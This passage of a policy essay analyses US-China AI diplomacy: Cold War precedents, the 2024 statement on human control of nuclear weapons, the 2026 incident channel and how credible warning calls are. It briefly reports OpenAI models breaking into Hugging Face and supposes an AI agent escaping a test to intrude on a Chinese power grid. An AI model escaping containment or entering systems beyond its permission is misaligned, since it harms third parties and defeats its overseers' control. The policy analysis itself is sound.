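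Earlier talks had also led the two governments to agree, after the 2024 meeting in Geneva, that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Mythos probably helped restart the talks, but the timing alone can't show that it mattered more than years of argument. Those arguments may also have prepared officials to see the model as a danger to both countries.

Mythos was unusually persuasive evidence because outsiders could easily confirm software flaws once companies had fixed them. Until then, they mostly had to trust Anthropic, which benefits when people think its models are powerful. Mythos was evidence of what people could do with AI, rather than evidence that AI would escape human control.

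It could also make a government want such a model for itself. When China's state security minister listed Mythos among the dangers facing the country that September, he called for more Chinese technology.

### When experts agree and nobody listens

Governments can ignore talks between experts for years, as they did with AI between 2024 and 2026. They can also suspect that the experts are working for the other side, which was a reasonable suspicion during the Cold War. The Soviet government hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda and tried to control what its delegates said, though it controlled them less by the time they discussed missile defense. The American physicist Richard Garwin recalls meetings in Moscow where all the Soviet participants sometimes left the room. Velikhov assured the Americans that no word would be missed, which they took to mean that someone was recording them.

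Surveillance may have helped spread the Americans' ideas, because officials who monitored the discussions also learned the arguments. But scientists who are open with a rival can get into trouble at home. In 1986, Velikhov's committee published a book on cheap ways to defeat an American missile defense. Soviet citizens wrote letters demanding that the authors be prosecuted for revealing military plans, but the government ignored them.

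Experts can also agree because they have all made the same mistake. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an AI danger is serious. Suppose also that a panel of scientists would call the danger serious 80 percent of the time if it was, and 20 percent of the time if it wasn't. If one panel calls it serious, the government's estimate should rise to 50 percent. If a second panel in the rival country independently agrees, it should rise to 80 percent. But if the second panel has only reread the first one's data, the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

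Soviet and American findings on nuclear winter were not fully independent, because the Soviet scientists had adapted an American climate model. AI researchers in China and the United States likewise read many of the same papers. Including skeptics in the discussions would help. Velikhov's committee surprised some of its American contacts by talking to Edward Teller, who supported missile defense.

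Joint experiments can catch some mistakes that experts miss. In 1987, the head of a Soviet institute told Velikhov that he could detect nuclear warheads on ships from miles away. Velikhov told Gorbachev before anyone had checked the claim, and Gorbachev announced it to the world. Other Soviet scientists wrote to Gorbachev that the idea couldn't work, but their letter got stuck in the bureaucracy. When Soviet and American teams tested their detectors on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea in 1989, the institute's system failed. A different Soviet detector, mounted on a helicopter, found the warhead from 70 meters away. Scientists can test how well an AI model hacks in much the same way, but they can't yet test whether people would lose control of a future system.

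## What can rivals agree on without trusting each other?

Rivals can seek agreements even while their scientists disagree and they suspect each other. They can look for ones that require little sacrifice, don't change their relative positions, are worth keeping even if the other side is insincere, and are easy to quit.

### Four features that help

Keeping the sacrifice small mainly helps overcome disagreement about the danger. In the constructed example, state B would lose 100 in a catastrophe. It refused a pause because it would lose 5 by pausing and expected the pause to cut the probability of catastrophe by only 2 percentage points, which was worth 2. An emergency telephone line might take only 0.1 from B, so B would gain from the line if it cut the probability by more than 0.1 percentage points.

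Rivals are less suspicious of an agreement that leaves their relative positions unchanged. The 1963 test ban let the United States and the Soviet Union continue testing underground, so neither had much reason to see it as a trap. China had good reason to see it as one because it did not yet have a bomb.

Some agreements are worth keeping even if the other side cheats. After Able Archer, Leonard Perroots suggested that NATO move its exercise away from a Soviet holiday, which would have made Soviet alerts easier to recognize whatever Moscow intended. By contrast, a government that paused its AI program would regret the pause if its rival kept working in secret.

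An agreement that is easy to leave limits how much one side can lose if the other breaks it. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing had no treaty behind it, so when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, Kennedy could order underground tests within weeks. The drawback is that the lack of a treaty also made it easy for Khrushchev to leave.

Suspicious governments can accept an agreement that demands almost nothing of them. But a rival's willingness to sign it is poor evidence about whether the suspicion is justified, because an opportunist would also have little reason to refuse.

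### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. There, the two countries jointly affirmed for the first time "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024).

The statement has all four features. Neither country gave up a weapon or an AI model, and a country that keeps an unreliable machine from launching its own missiles is safer whatever its rival does. Either country could also leave easily. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who would take office in two months, would carry out the agreement, and Sullivan answered, "No, obviously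 not."

Sullivan also said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, so the two presidents had renounced something neither was about to do. He defended the statement as a start. He said the long-term risk was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in either field. When a reporter pointed out that China had refused to endorse a similar statement in Seoul earlier that year, Sullivan would not explain what had changed.

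Under the statement, a human who controls the decision to launch could still rely on AI to detect incoming missiles and recommend a response. An official with only minutes to decide may approve whatever the system recommends. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on red lines and bring in other nuclear powers.

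The White House also reported that the presidents had affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and stressed prudence in developing military AI. The English account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the sentence about nuclear weapons but neither of those points. Only the nuclear sentence clearly had both governments' public support, though the omission doesn't prove that Xi disagreed with the other two points.

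### An AI dialogue that neither summit text mentioned

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments left AI out of their main accounts of the meeting. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covered aircraft, soybeans and beef. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) listed health, tourism and law enforcement among the areas for cooperation. Several days later, on May 19, a ministry spokesman said the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

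*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) describes the two governments' accounts of the overall summit as "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it. The AI talks were just as vague. Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors, while the Chinese announcement gave no agenda.

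Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but on July 21 Reuters was still reporting them as a plan. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI.

In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommended that the two countries exchange technical practices without negotiating anything. The talks would cover only shared risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, and would leave out export controls. A government that can't win concessions in such talks has less reason to exaggerate or hide its fear.

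### Two names for one dialogue

On September 20, four days before Xi came to the White House, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on chips, the topic Beijing most wanted to discuss (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

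Within a week, both governments had announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, quotes the two announcements, which differ by only a few words.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
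| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence". But the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but researchers use it for systems far more capable than people. In an emergency, an official who wanted to avoid reporting a break-in by an ordinary AI agent could argue that the agent wasn't superintelligent.

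The Chinese and US militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted to keep the AI dialogue modest, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

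### Shenzhen and the chip rule

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favored "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

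Bessent described a more specific agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version could cover much less, because commanders might not call a drone's choice of target a major action, even though it is a military decision. Either version would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but Bessent was describing the agreement in an interview, not quoting a joint text.

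It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The presidents did discuss AI that month, and since both governments had promised only an "exchange", either could count that conversation as the exchange. But neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. The governments also don't appear to have said publicly what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel, how quickly a warning must go out, or what the recipient must do. Berkowitz had pointed out in September that nobody knew what would trigger an alert (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

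On November 16, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed" and that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license, as AsiaOne reported.

The summit went ahead despite the rule. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments had kept chips out of their AI talks, so a new dispute over chips did not automatically end those talks.

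Nobody has measured how the rule affected Chinese trust. Chinese commentators had predicted in July that controls would tighten, and people who already expected this learned little from the rule. Officials who had hoped for better would have been more disappointed. In September, Xi had told Trump that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language news site (2026). The rule broke no known promise, since Greer had publicly excluded chips from the talks. But it changed the two countries' relative positions in AI while they were promoting an agreement that left those positions unchanged.

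### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

Small agreements may make larger ones easier to reach. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides might start with something relatively easy, which could "build more mutual trust". He was talking about farm trade, but the AI talks also started small. The 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons. Two years later, the governments had added a dialogue and an incident channel, and Bessent was describing an agreement on military decisions in general.

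There is some precedent in the Cold War for rivals starting with limited monitoring and accepting more intrusive checks later. Soviet leaders let American scientists run seismometers in Kazakhstan before agreeing to much more intrusive inspections under the INF Treaty, though Gorbachev had other reasons to accept the inspections.

A less hopeful view is that small agreements substitute for restraint that neither government wants. Trump opposes strong rules, and Xi wants AI to develop quickly as well as steadily. Announcing an incident channel lets both presidents appear responsible without slowing AI development. The 1963 test ban may have worked this way. It reduced fallout without stopping the superpowers' underground tests, and 33 years passed before Clinton signed a complete ban. But this doesn't prove that the partial ban delayed the complete one, and without it the superpowers might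 have gone on testing in the atmosphere.

So far, agreements between the United States and China have covered more subjects without requiring either country to give up much more. That fits the less hopeful view better, but the evidence is still thin because the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for much of those two years. If small agreements are making larger ones possible, later agreements should begin to require real sacrifices.

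The incident channel could be worth having even if it leads to no larger agreement. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, has warned that distrustful powers could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. A phone call that prevented one such mistake would benefit both countries, even if they were still racing each other.

### When a warning looks like an alibi

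Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's computers. American officials call Chinese officials, say it was an accident, and ask that the company disconnect the affected computers. The Chinese officials might suspect that the call is cover for a deliberate attack, or an attempt to find out how well China detects intruders. American officials could suspect the same of a Chinese call.

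The timing of a warning call can help the recipient decide whether a break-in was an accident or an attack. Suppose the recipient initially puts the chance of an accident at 30 percent and the chance of an attack at 70 percent.

| What the other government does | Chance if it was an accident | Chance if it was an attack | Recipient's estimate that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns before the recipient notices the break-in | 40% | 2% | 90% |
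| Warns only after the recipient notices | 30% | 48% | 21% |
| Says nothing | 30% | 50% | 20% |

When a government warns a rival about an accident that could look like an attack, an early warning is convincing because a real attacker would seldom give up surprise. A late warning is hardly better than silence and leaves an honest government looking guilty, because an attacker who has been caught would also want to call the attack an accident.

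A government can't warn a rival promptly if it learns of an incident late. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the two companies were in a position to know before any official in Washington. Whether Beijing would believe an American warning may therefore depend on how soon companies must report incidents to their own government and whether someone is on duty to pass the reports on.

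If governments must send alerts only about "national security events", a government can keep an embarrassing failure quiet by deciding that it didn't qualify. The channel would also slightly favor whichever country is behind. While American models were ahead, the United States would probably have more to report, and China could learn something from each report about what those models can do.

The channel would be evidence that small agreements are leading to larger ones only if it carried a warning that hurt the sender. An American or Chinese official would have to report a failure of their own country's AI before the other side discovered it, with enough technical detail for the other side's engineers to check. The recipient would then have to help contain the problem without using the report as propaganda. If the two governments then lowered the threshold for alerts or let each other observe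 safety tests, they would be accepting larger sacrifices than before. Complaints about the other country's AI would be much weaker evidence, since an opportunist would send those too.

A channel that goes unused is harder to interpret, because there may have been no serious incidents, or neither government may have wanted to admit one. The second explanation would become more likely if journalists revealed that an AI system had crossed into the other country's networks and that officials had known for weeks without calling.

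Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could publish a definition of an incident and name the offices responsible for the channel without slowing any AI project. If they don't do even that, it will be a worse sign than their failure to agree on a pause.
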